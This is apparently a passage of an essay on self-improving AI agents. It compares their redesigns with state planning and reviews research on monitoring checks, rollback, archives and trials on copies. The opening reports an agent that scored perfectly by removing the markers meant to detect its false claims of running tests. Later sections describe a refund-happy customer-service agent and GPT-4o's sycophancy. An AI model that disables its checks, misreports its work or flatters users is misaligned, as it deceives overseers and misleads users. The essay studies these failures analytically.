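An agent has no officials to lie to it, but it may be able to rewrite whatever produces its reports. Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) describes an attempt to stop agents from claiming to have run tests they had never run. The attempt used markers in the agents' records to detect false claims. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers, which disabled the detector but left the false claims in place.

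A Chinese official who exaggerated a harvest did so knowingly, but the agent can produce a false report without intending to deceive. A search that keeps high-scoring versions will keep one that disables the check as readily as one that solves the problem.

An honestly given score can also mislead an agent. Shao and colleagues introduced the term "misevolution" in 2025 for harm that develops as an agent changes itself in ordinary use, without anyone attacking it. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent learns from its stored experience that refunds please customers, and starts giving too many. The customers' ratings are sincere, but they don't account for what the refunds cost the shop.

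*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) tested whether an agent skilled enough to improve a program would also notice when the program stopped working. It used five settings, including arcade games, a simulated computer service and a set of office-type applications. Agents built on language models wrote programs for these tasks and improved them by studying the programs' failures, but the agents themselves did not change. Some were also told to write checks on whatever their programs' rules relied on. The researchers then ran the finished programs without the agents, changed the environment in ways that left the task possible, and counted a failure whenever a program kept less than half of its original performance.

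For programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the checks missed 52 percent of failures in one arcade game, 55 percent in another, 64 percent in the computer service and 89 percent in the office applications. In the fifth setting, a survival game, they caught all eight failures. The exact rates are uncertain because the researchers had few independent programs in most settings. They can rule out a true miss rate below half only for the office applications.

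A check can pass while the program fails completely. In the game Seaquest, a submarine picks up divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver raised the number on board by one. The researchers then made the divers swim away. The submarine never reached one again, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm, while rescues fell to zero. In three settings where checks had missed more than half of failures, the researchers compared them with an alarm that went off whenever successes fell below half their usual number. That alarm missed only 7 to 9 percent of failures.

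The agents could usually repair the failures once someone called them back, so their weakness was in noticing them. The improvement process had given them no practice at this, because it kept a new version only if that version did the task better, and the quality of the checks had no effect on the score.

Monitoring more statistics helped up to a point. When Cao and colleagues added 32 randomly chosen statistics from the programs' records to the existing checks, the share of missed failures in Seaquest fell from about half to 4 percent, with hardly any extra false alarms. But when they asked Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number, its monitors caught every failure and also raised an alarm in 99.8 percent of normal games. An agent that measures everything will always find that something has changed, so it still has to know which changes matter.

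Telling Codex what the checks were for worked better. Once its instructions explained that only a failed check would call it back, new programs missed 6 percent of failures in Seaquest, down from 69 percent, and none in the office applications, down from 95 percent. Three other models, all open-weight, still missed 84 to 100 percent. Poor coverage is therefore not inevitable in self-improving systems. It may come from a missing instruction, and adding one paragraph may be enough to fix it for a capable agent.

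### An update that users liked

People can also misread quick feedback on an AI system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's staff chose the update based on test results, much as a self-editing agent would choose changes to itself.

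OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the model became sycophantic. The company added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes to memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

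Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good results, and it released the model. Users gave their ratings almost immediately and presumably meant them, but people often enjoy being agreed with, and a rating of one answer doesn't measure whether following the advice did them good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

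Quick feedback also helped to end the episode. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model was behaving badly, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The company had made five major updates in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks, so its delay ratio, measured as above, was about 0.04. It had built nothing else on the faulty version.

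This fault was easy to see once hundreds of millions of people were using the model, but a subtler one might not have been. If a chatbot slowly made its users less willing to consult their friends, each conversation could look good, and the harm might take a year to appear in anything a company measures.

### Where quick feedback works

Quick feedback works very well for tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can verify answers, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the working time a skilled person needs. That length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities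 are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that it now reaches up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

The improvement sometimes extends to tasks that don't count toward the score. Wang and colleagues took an agent that had improved itself on SWE-bench and tested it on 207 tasks outside that set. It solved 40.1 percent of them, compared with 34.8 percent for the version it started from. So the objection that self-editing systems only learn to pass their own tests is too strong.

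It is harder to say how far such gains carry over to other work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks and so exaggerates what models can do in real work. OpenAI's internal figures support part of this. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent seven months earlier. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Progress on real work is fast but uneven, and it lags behind progress on benchmarks.

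METR's own tests support this. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent would need to design useful tests to widen its own coverage. Codex wrote good checks when it knew their purpose, but the researchers had already decided what counted as success in each task. Deciding what is worth measuring seems to be harder than writing the checks.

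Even checkable abilities become harder to measure as they grow. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for one model ranged from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. Longer tasks would narrow the range, but they take time to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that establishing the difficulty of fifty 32-hour tasks, by having two people attempt each one, would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. If an agent edits itself faster as it improves, its tests may get slower at the same time, and both changes would raise its delay ratio.

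People working close to a project can't always make up for missing feedback with their own impressions. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal polls, the company's employees put the gain in their own working speed as high as twelvefold. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed is not the same as the company's. It also warned that its own figure might overstate the real gain, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check.

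An agent can therefore trust quick feedback on some of its properties much more than on others. Within minutes, it can measure how fast its code runs and how much memory it uses, and check whether a program returns the right output on given cases and whether a formal proof is valid. Rare failures take many more tests to detect. If a redesign causes a serious error once in 10,000 tasks, a benchmark of 500 tasks has only a 5 percent chance of showing it, and the agent would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95 percent chance. A fast agent might run that many in a few days, but they would reveal the error only if they included the situations that cause it and the scorer could recognise it.

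Slow changes of value, like those from Gandhi's pills, are harder still to detect, because each step can be too small to measure. Suppose an agent refuses to help with fraud 90 percent of the time, and each daily edit lowers that by a tenth of a percentage point. To tell one day's version from the next with reasonable confidence, a tester would need to send about 720,000 requests to each. After a hundred edits the rate has fallen to 80 percent, and the tester needs only about 100 requests to each version to tell the latest from the first. A designer who has kept the original and thought to test for fraud can find the change in an afternoon.

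## Saving earlier versions and going back to them

A designer who discovers that a hundred small edits have made an agent more willing to help with fraud can restore the original if someone kept a copy. State planners seldom had a way to go back, and Scott thought they should have tried to preserve one. In the conclusion of *Seeing Like a State*, he offers planners four rules of thumb. They should take small steps and observe the effects of each before taking the next, favour changes that are easy to undo, plan on surprises, and expect people who join a project later to know how to improve it. Working Library's *Take small steps* treats these rules as methods for acting when nobody can know what will happen.

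Scott therefore treats the ability to reverse a change as a remedy. He quotes the ecologist Aldo Leopold, whose first rule of intelligent tinkering was to "keep all the parts". In a note, however, Scott lets planners set reversibility aside if catastrophe seems imminent and they must decide quickly.

Nobody could keep all the parts of a German forest, and farming skills last only as long as the people who have them. At a Soviet congress held after 1989, most of the specialists wanted to break up the collective farms. They envied China, where they imagined that only twenty-five years of collectivization had left much of the peasants' enterprise intact. Soviet farms had been collective for about sixty years, so probably few of the farmers who had worked their own land in the 1920s were still alive.

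A stored program doesn't fade like this. A model with 32 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes, which a computer can copy in minutes and check bit for bit. The foresters would have had to know about fungi to preserve them on purpose, but people can copy an agent completely without understanding it, including skills nobody has described. Restoring that copy can therefore break the fourth link in the failure chain, the loss of practical knowledge, and the sixth, the lack of a way back.

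### Five conditions for going back to help

Going back to an earlier version helps only if the saved copy is complete, someone notices the fault, whoever decides still wants to go back, the old version still suits current conditions, and people can undo or bear the harm the agent has already done.

A saved copy can easily leave something out. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites the code around its language model while it works. The agent can separately restore its code, memory and sandbox, the isolated computing environment where it carries out tasks. But one common kind of sandbox snapshot leaves out the working memory of any program running at the time. If the snapshot was taken halfway through a long calculation, an agent restored from it would get its files back but have to start the calculation again.

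An agent could also try to undo a change by reversing it step by step. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose changes to an agent for 600 tasks, along with instructions for undoing each one. Of the 478 changes that improved the agent, 197 (41 percent) failed a test of whether the instructions would restore the earlier state in a range of situations. Even a simple change may need different instructions depending on the earlier state. If an agent sets a time limit to 60 seconds, undoing this means setting it back to 30 if that was the earlier limit, but deleting the setting if there was no limit.

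Most of the failures occurred because the original set of undo commands did not cover files, network connections or the order of processing steps. With a larger set and several attempts, the model produced working undo instructions for 180 of the 197 changes.

Sah and colleagues tested whether an agent could undo one change after making others, and found that copies of the affected parts, saved beforehand, worked better than written instructions. When the other changes affected different parts of the agent, copies restored the right state in all 300 cases and instructions did so in 243. When the changes affected the same part, copies succeeded in only 159 cases and instructions in 131. An agent can still restore its whole earlier state, but it then loses every good change it has made since, and there are more of these the longer a fault goes unnoticed.

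Some faults go unnoticed because the agent keeps working. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention a system called MOSS that restores its previous version if an update fails a health check. They point out that an update can pass and still make the agent worse at tasks it used to do well. Suppose an agent fails 20 percent of its tasks. An update fixes a quarter of those failures, adding 5 percentage points to the success rate, but spoils a tenth of the tasks the agent used to complete, subtracting 8. The success rate falls from 80 to 77 percent. The program still runs normally, so it passes the health check, and a test on the old failures shows an improvement. Neither result would lead anyone to restore the earlier version.

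Whoever decides whether to go back must also want to. Gandhi after fifty pills wouldn't want an antidote, and even an owner whose values haven't changed may hesitate if going back means falling behind a rival. The agent may also be unable to go back. Krentsel and colleagues warn that a bad edit can disable both the agent and the code it would use to repair itself. In their design, a small program called the guardian, which the agent can't edit, decides which version runs. The guardian must be able to stop the agent if it freezes, because the agent can't ask for help then.

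An earlier version may no longer work if the world has changed since it was saved. The woman from Novosibirsk who defended the Soviet farmers' initiative added that they might need credit and supplies. They could not simply resume the farming of the 1920s, because the economy that had supported it was gone. A stored program can likewise go out of date if the rules it has to follow change.

Restoring an earlier copy of an agent also doesn't undo what the agent has done in the outside world. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent crashes just after making a payment and its software restores a copy from just before the payment. The restored agent has no record of having paid, so it pays again. A bank would normally recognise a repeat payment by its reference number, but the agent makes up a new number, so the payment looks new. The agent paid twice in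 all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. A company can usually recover or absorb a second payment of $500, but it can't do either with a wrong dose of medicine.

### What a way back is worth

Suppose a change has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 40 percent chance of losing 20. On average it is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so an agent that can't go back should refuse it. Now suppose the agent has a saved copy and notices a bad change with probability d, and that a fault it notices costs only 3, including the time spent going back. The change is then worth

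0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × (3d + 20(1 − d)) = −2 + 6.8d.

This is positive once d exceeds about 0.29, so even an agent that misses two faults in three should now accept a change it would otherwise have refused.

That calculation assumes that a fault does the same damage whether the agent can't undo it or doesn't notice it. But an unnoticed fault can keep doing harm while the agent builds other changes on it. If that damage totals 200, the change is worth −74 + 78.8d, which is positive only if d exceeds about 0.94.

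| Chance of noticing a fault | Value if an unnoticed fault costs 20 | Value if an unnoticed fault costs 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −74.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | −34.6 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | −3.1 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

If an agent has a 90 percent chance of noticing each fault and makes a hundred such changes, it can expect 60 to succeed, for a gain of 600. It will notice and undo 36 of the other 40, for a loss of 108, and miss four. If each missed fault reduces the total by 20, the agent has a net gain of 412, but if each reduces it by 200, the agent has a net loss of 308. An agent that couldn't undo changes would have made none of these and so avoided the four faults. Being able to undo changes makes bolder ones worthwhile, and most of the remaining risk then comes from faults that nobody notices.

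An agent may easily overestimate d, because the faults it misses don't appear in its records. After a hundred changes, its log would contain 36 faults, all found and undone. A designer could get a better estimate by planting faults and counting how many the agent finds, although planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

Economists reached a similar result by asking what people lose when they can't go back. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. If people may later learn more about what the land is worth, developing it now is worth less than a comparison of average benefits suggests, because it gives up the chance to use that knowledge. Economists call the value of keeping that chance quasi-option value, and it depends on learning something in time to act on it. Likewise, a saved copy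 adds nothing to the value of a change if d is zero.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a closely related idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their opening example, a firm can build a factory for $1,600 that makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $200 now. Next year the price will move to $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773, so the firm should wait.

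Suppose, however, that the seller would take the factory back next year for the full $1,600. Building now would then be worth about $827, and the firm should build at once. The firm has no reason to wait if it can undo the decision, as long as it learns what it needs to know before the offer expires. It will certainly learn the price of widgets, but an agent that has changed its own memory or judgement cannot be sure it will find out what went wrong.

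### An archive that kept the wrong version

An agent with a large archive still needs a way to choose which version to run. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how self-editing systems make this choice after a stored program becomes unsafe.

Zhang and colleagues used programs that carried out requests only when the person making them had permission, which could lapse partway through. The tasks covered login sessions, access to files, approval to use tools, and users' consent. Each history started with a program they knew was correct. In the main comparison of stored scores, a language model then repeatedly edited programs to reduce their running costs without breaking any rule. A program passed only if it did everything it had permission to do and nothing else, so it couldn't pass by refusing every request.

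The simplest correct program queried the central authority before every action, which used 12 units each time. Reading a permission's version number used only 1 unit, so the language model found an obvious saving. A program could store the authority's answer and query it again only if the version number had changed. For ten requests under an unchanged permission, this reduced the units used for checking from 120 to about 21, and the new program passed every test.

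Zhang and colleagues then added a rule that let one permission depend on another higher up. Cancelling the higher permission also cancelled the lower one, but did not change the lower one's version number. The program relying on that number therefore kept acting without permission, while the original program still worked correctly because it checked with the authority every time.

The main test followed 48 histories for up to 100 edits each, using parts of two existing self-improvement systems, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine. The new rule took effect after the eighth edit. When the system chose programs by their stored scores, 22 of the 48 histories ended with an unsafe program running, though all 22 of their archives also held a correct one. In one history, the unsafe program dated from the third edit and had a stored score of about 0.108, but would have scored zero under the new rule.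 The ninth and thirteenth edits produced correct replacements, but the system kept running the unsafe program until the hundredth edit because it still used the old score.

Zhang and colleagues also went back to the twentieth edit, rescored every stored program under the new rule, and continued the search to the sixtieth.

| Result at the sixtieth edit, out of 48 | Old scores | New scores |
|---|---|---|
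| Unsafe on the main tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the main tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

The independent tests combined events in ways the main tests did not. One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. Checking one request updated this number, which made an outdated answer to another request look current. Rescoring an archive can't reveal a fault that the new tests don't cover.

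GPT-5.6 Sol edited half of the histories, including all 22 unsafe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited the other half, and its programs more often failed by refusing requests they should have carried out. On another task, built around real permission-checking software, relying on old scores also preserved an unsafe program written by Sonnet. The problem therefore isn't limited to one model, though how often it occurs clearly depends on the model and the task.

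A common precaution is to go back to the last version that passed its tests. In a related experiment with 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues looked up the most recent program in each history that had passed everything before the rules changed. Under the new rule, 20 of the 72 were unsafe, 15 had other faults and only 37 were fully correct. The researchers also found that no history ended with an unsafe program in charge if the system retested the program it was about to run, whereas 22 did if it retested only the programs it was about to edit, the same number as without any retesting.

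Old scores were one reason faulty programs kept running. Another was that many self-editing systems keep the current version if none of the proposed replacements passes, which is a mistake when the current version has failed too. Zhang and colleagues took 42 programs known to be unsafe and asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet to repair them, with two attempts per program. Between them, the models failed 14 times to produce a version that passed. In all 14 cases, keeping the current program left it unsafe, while restoring the original made it safe.

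Going back to the original also helped with repairs. Three weaker models had six rounds to repair the 42 unsafe programs. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models had edited the faulty code, compared with only one when they had edited the original. Most of the difference came from one model, Qwen3 Coder, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet repaired nearly every program either way. A sufficiently capable agent may therefore have less need to start its repairs from the original, but it still needs something safe to run while it works on them.

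Sometimes the archive contains no safe version. In 24 further histories, Zhang and colleagues introduced a rule requiring a receipt. This made every stored program invalid, including the original, so the only safe option was to pause. Systems that kept the current program running while they looked for a repair acted unsafely, and systems that paused did not. The pauses were short, with a correct program ready after one round of editing in 23 of the histories and after two in the other. A longer pause could itself cause harm if people depended on the agent.

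Self-editing still had benefits with these safeguards in place. In 288 histories where the rules did not change, systems that went back to whichever stored program passed the current tests all ended with a correct program. On average, that program used 43.5 percent fewer resources to run than the original. With weaker early testing and no way to return to earlier versions, the saving was 60.9 percent, but only 193 of the 288 final programs were correct. These figures exclude testing. If each version did only one batch of work, testing used more resources than the edits saved. With a hundred batches per version, total resource use, including testing, was still about 35 percent below the original's.

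Zhang and colleagues made going back easier than it would often be, because they supplied a correct original, reliable tests and exact rules, and the language model doing the editing never changed. The original also still worked after most of the rule changes because it relied on fewer assumptions, which might not be true of an early version of another agent. Even so, the experiments show that storing a good version isn't enough. In the 22 histories, the copy was complete and the new tests could detect the fault, but the system relied on old results and kept running the unsafe program.

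### Logs that let an agent undo its own changes

Restoring a whole agent also erases its memory of what went wrong. An agent restored to last week's version may repeat the same bad edit, just as it may repeat a payment. Several recent designs avoid this by keeping a history that no restore can erase.

Exo keeps a history of messages, actions and code changes, and the agent can't edit or delete any entry in it. Going back to an earlier version adds another entry, so the agent can recover last week's code and still look up why this week's failed. The protected part of the system, which includes the history and the guardian, is about 20,000 lines of code, while the starting code the agent may rewrite is only about 1,000. The agent can still make useful changes under this protection. On a set of tasks involving everyday applications, the self-editing agent cost 61 percent less to run than the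 same agent without the power to edit itself, and it passed the same share of tests.

ActiveGraph, the system in Nakajima's *The Log is the Agent* (2026), relies even more on its log. It works out the agent's current state by replaying every event in order, much as someone could calculate a bank balance from every deposit and withdrawal. Changes to the agent's rules are events too. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the log also stores their answers, and a replay reuses them. A user can then fork the agent, starting a second history from any point in the first. If a fork changes one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, only the steps from there on have to be run again.

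Going back to saved versions would be a good way to find out which of a hundred edits caused a fault. Suppose an agent performed well before the first edit and badly after the last. It could test the version after edit 50, then the one after edit 25 or 75, depending on the result, and keep halving the range. If a single edit introduced the fault, seven tests would be enough to find it. The method fails if the fault comes from several edits acting together or shows only after months of use. Nakajima has not yet built a self-improving agent on ActiveGraph, so its value for this purpose is still only a reasonable expectation.

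*Code Is the Body* (2026) describes a system called Autogenesis that keeps separate version histories for an agent's instructions, tools and memory, so that it can restore an earlier version of one without changing the others. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) recommends recording where each change an agent keeps came from, what it affects and how to undo it. In *Ouroboros* (2026), changes to an agent's core code must pass a review before they take effect, and going back restores an earlier version that also passed. But if the rules have changed since, a past review, like an old test score, may not show that the version meets the current ones.

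A more basic limitation of the guardian in Exo is that by default it checks only that the new code builds, meaning that the computer can turn it into a working program. The program that relied on old permissions would have passed that check. Krentsel and colleagues suggest stricter guardians, which could examine a new version's behaviour or ask a person to approve it, but these would take longer and cost more.

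A permanent history also has drawbacks. Nakajima's system has to replay a run in full, even one of a million events, so replaying gets slower as the log grows. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, points out a conflict with privacy. If someone asks an agent to forget their medical history, a log that nobody can alter will still contain it, and so may any summaries the agent made from it.

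A log can keep a restored agent from repeating some actions, but it can't undo what the agent has already done to the outside world. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a separate record of irreversible actions, so that a restored agent about to repeat a payment would find that it had already made it. They haven't yet built this system, and it would rely on a language model to recognise when two differently worded requests mean the same thing.

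An agent that can't undo an action may be able to compensate for it, for example by refunding a customer or sending a correction after a misleading letter. But a refund doesn't restore the customer's trust, and a correction can't make a competitor forget a trade secret. Of the 435 works *Always-On Agents* examined, only 27 offered any kind of rollback, and none tested whether an agent could reverse its external actions after its permission for them had lapsed.

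An agent could reduce this problem by delaying its outside actions, or having them checked, for a while after each redesign. It might hold its letters for a day before sending them, or ask a person to approve large payments, until the new version had a record of good work. But a delay would have to last long enough for the fault to show. Holding letters for a day would catch a version that addressed them to the wrong people, but not one whose advice turned out to be bad a year later.

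## Trying changes on copies instead of following a plan

Delaying a redesigned agent's letters protects people from a version whose quality nobody knows yet. Often the agent could have tested the change on a copy first. It can make forty altered copies of itself overnight, give them all the same tasks, and delete all but the best. A state can't do this because it has only one society. When Nyerere moved Tanzania's farmers into villages, he couldn't compare the result with a Tanzania in which they had stayed where they were.

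Trying changes on copies may matter more than stored versions, self-knowledge or quick feedback, because it could let an agent redesign itself without the overall understanding a planner needs. A planner has to predict what a change will do, which requires a good understanding of the system. An agent choosing among forty finished copies only has to recognise the best result, which it can do even if it understands the system incompletely.

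### Improvement without understanding

The Darwin Gödel Machine offers a way to check how much its edits depend on understanding. It prompts each edit with a task picked at random from those the parent failed. If the language model's diagnosis of that failure guides the edit, the child should repair that task more often than the parent's other failures. If the diagnosis makes no difference, a child that repairs 4 of its parent's 40 failures has a 10 percent chance of having repaired the chosen one.

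He added up these chances for 145 edits in the system's public logs. Chance alone would produce an average of 16.4 repairs of the chosen task, and the edits made 12. The shortfall is small enough to be luck, but the analysis would probably have detected a real advantage of eight percentage points. He took the idea from a 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who showed that bacteria become resistant to a virus through mutations that arise whether or not the virus is present.

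The diagnoses may still have been useful. The system prompts for general improvements, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failed task. Early in one run, three different failures in two software projects led to the same proposal, to let the agent change a range of lines instead of rewriting a whole file. An edit like that might help equally with every failure, a benefit the analysis can't detect. But a typical edit in the main run did little good overall, since it repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6.

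Edits that do almost no good on average can still produce large gains if an agent keeps only the best ones. Suppose each edit is equally likely to raise an agent's score by 5 points or lower it by 5. If the agent adopts every edit, its score doesn't change on average. If it instead makes four copies each round, each with a different edit, and keeps the best, at least one copy will be an improvement 15 times out of 16, and the agent will gain about 4.4 points per round on average. After eight rounds, an agent that started at 20 percent would be at about 55 percent.

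He simulated the real system in much the same way. The simulated edits had an average effect of zero, but the spread of their effects, the share that produced a working agent and the noise in the scores matched the logs. The simulation followed the system's rules for choosing parents and adding children to the archive. He compared three versions of the system on SWE-bench tasks. In the version without an archive, every working child replaced its parent, even if it scored lower.

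| Version of the system | Best score reached | Median in simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.65 |
| The first agent makes every edit | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.31–0.59 |
| No archive | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23–0.27 |

The version without an archive started at 0.20 and never got above 0.233 in 80 rounds. Selection among edits with no average benefit is therefore enough to explain why the full system succeeded and this one failed. It may not be the actual explanation, because He took the simulation's settings from the same runs it reproduces, and other mechanisms might fit equally well. The comparison also can't separate the value of keeping old versions from the value of choosing by score, since removing the archive removed both.

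The editor's skill did affect how often an edit produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, 49 percent of attempts succeeded when agents edited themselves, but only 33 percent did when the first agent made every edit. The first agent's success rate also fell, from 42 percent in the first half of the run to 23 percent in the second. An editor has to be competent enough to change the code without breaking it, even if it can't tell which changes will help.

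### Edits that repaired the right fault

Two controlled studies by He with small language models showed that feedback can guide edits under other conditions. In the first, a four-billion-parameter model answered 180 questions by following short written instructions. A copy of the model then received one question the model had got wrong, along with the correct answer, and revised the instructions. Of 27 usable revisions, 14 fixed the question shown, compared with 7.6 expected by chance.

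Those revisions lowered the overall score by 19 percentage points on average. They repaired about 10 of the 37 wrong answers and broke about 44 of the 143 right ones. More than half of the broken answers failed because they were too long or in the wrong form, not because the model had reached a different answer. One line of the original instructions told the model to keep its reasoning short and finish in a set format. Revisions that kept this line lost about 5 points on average, and those that rewrote it lost 26. The line was unrelated to the failure the model was trying to fix, and an editor could easily take it for a formality.

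He then planted mistakes in the instructions, such as a rule to round every arithmetic result to the nearest ten. Revisions prompted by a failure now raised the score by 5.4 points on average, because many failures had the same cause and removing it repaired several at once. The second study compared showing a model its own failure with showing it a similar one from the same category. Seeing its own failure made Qwen3-4B 20 percentage points more likely to repair it. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 7 points and could have been chance.

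So a diagnosis can help an editor fix the intended fault, but the editor can't use it to predict what else the edit will damage. Selection catches that damage, because a copy that repairs 10 answers and breaks 44 loses to its parent, whatever the reason.

### Skills that nobody has described

Selection can therefore protect practical knowledge without anyone putting it into words, and state planners had no comparable safeguard. An agent may be unable to describe a skill, and its designers may not know the skill exists, but a copy that has lost the skill will do worse on tasks that need it.

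Testing edits on copies protects a skill only if enough of the test tasks need it. Suppose an agent is good at spotting misfiled records, and an edit destroys this skill while raising its score on all other tasks by 1 percentage point. If 3 percent of the test tasks need the skill, the edited copy scores about 2 points lower and the original is kept. If only half a percent need it, the edited copy scores higher and replaces the original. Even the 2-point loss is only about one task in a test of sixty, so chance could easily hide it.

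Scott raises this problem in his chapter on scientific agriculture. A research station's plots are more uniform than most farms, and its staff look after them more carefully than a farmer with too little labour could. Researchers usually vary one or two things, such as the seed or the amount of fertiliser, and measure the yield of a single crop. This makes mixed planting hard to study, and it leaves out much of what farmers want from a crop, such as straw for thatch or a harvest that survives a bad year. A trial lasting a few seasons also misses slow damage to the soil. So the variety that does best on the plot may be a poor choice for the farm. Scott admires farmers who try out new seed and methods on their own land, and doesn't object to experiments as such.

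Self-editing agents face a similar difficulty. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* tested two methods of improving the same starting agent. The first, the Darwin Gödel Machine, selected successors by their scores on sixty tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The second, ELITE, used no task scores. In each round, its language model wrote up to seven separate edits to the same parent, read the resulting programs, and combined the changes that seemed to fit together. The new version replaced its parent if it passed basic checks that it ran properly. The paper's results are averages of three runs with one language model.

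| Tasks solved | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Selected by Pro scores (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Combined by reading the code (ELITE) | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |

The selected agents gained a great deal on the tasks used to choose them. On the other two sets they gained nothing but lost very little, so the skills those tasks needed mostly survived. ELITE came close to their results on the first set and did better on the others, which is evidence that understanding the code helps. But it still depended on a simple kind of trial, the basic checks. Without them, its agents ended up worse than the starting agent on all three sets.

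### A rewrite of half a million lines

A much larger redesign better shows what tests can protect. Developers use a program called Bun to run and build JavaScript applications. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude, working in parallel under his supervision, replaced 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The project came close to self-redesign because Claude Code, the tool that ran the copies, runs on Bun.

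From Scott's account, we would expect trouble, because the rewrite replaced everything at once and five years of work on Bun had presumably left it full of small fixes whose reasons nobody remembered. Sumner preserved much of the knowledge in those fixes by having Claude translate the 1,448 files almost mechanically, keeping the old design, so that a fix could survive even if nobody knew what it was for. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on the rest. Other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the new code and were told to assume it was wrong.

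He also had an unusually thorough set of tests. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old program and the new one. On one Linux system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner adopted the new code only after it had passed on all six platforms, and he reports that the final run included every test. One test had failed because it required an error when Bun read data nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version needed less memory for each level, so it could read the data.

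The rewrite nevertheless caused 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), all since fixed. One came from a command that Zig always runs but whose Rust equivalent is left out of release versions. As a result, live updating of web pages failed in some projects, although it still worked in the debug versions that developers use to look for faults. Another came from a placeholder that Claude had left in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and crashed. The test projects were evidently too small to reveal the problem, just as a trial on a small plot can miss problems that appear on a large farm.

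More faults from the move to Rust may have come to light later. *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026), the notes for the next release, lists at least eight bugs as regressions in version 1.4.0, including web requests that ended too early. The notes don't identify the cause, and 1.4.0 contained many other changes. Version 1.4.0 also fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count. After 2,000 builds of the same project, the old version was using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one 0.6.

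Users supplied tests that the developers lacked. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, had found that the old Bun couldn't recover its database connections after a virtual machine paused and resumed. Prisma tried the Rust version on the same problem before launching a service that runs on it. Developers can also turn a failure into a permanent test. When version 1.4.1 broke programs built with a popular web framework, the developers fixed the fault and added a test for it, according to *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026). A test suite built up this way stores practical knowledge, because it records what has to keep working even if nobody can explain everything that makes it work.

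The rewrite suggests that replacing a whole system doesn't have to destroy the practical knowledge in it. The old version stayed in use while Claude built and tested the new one, so most mistakes harmed nobody. Soviet farmers had to live on the collective farms while the state found out whether the farms worked.

### Governments that run trials

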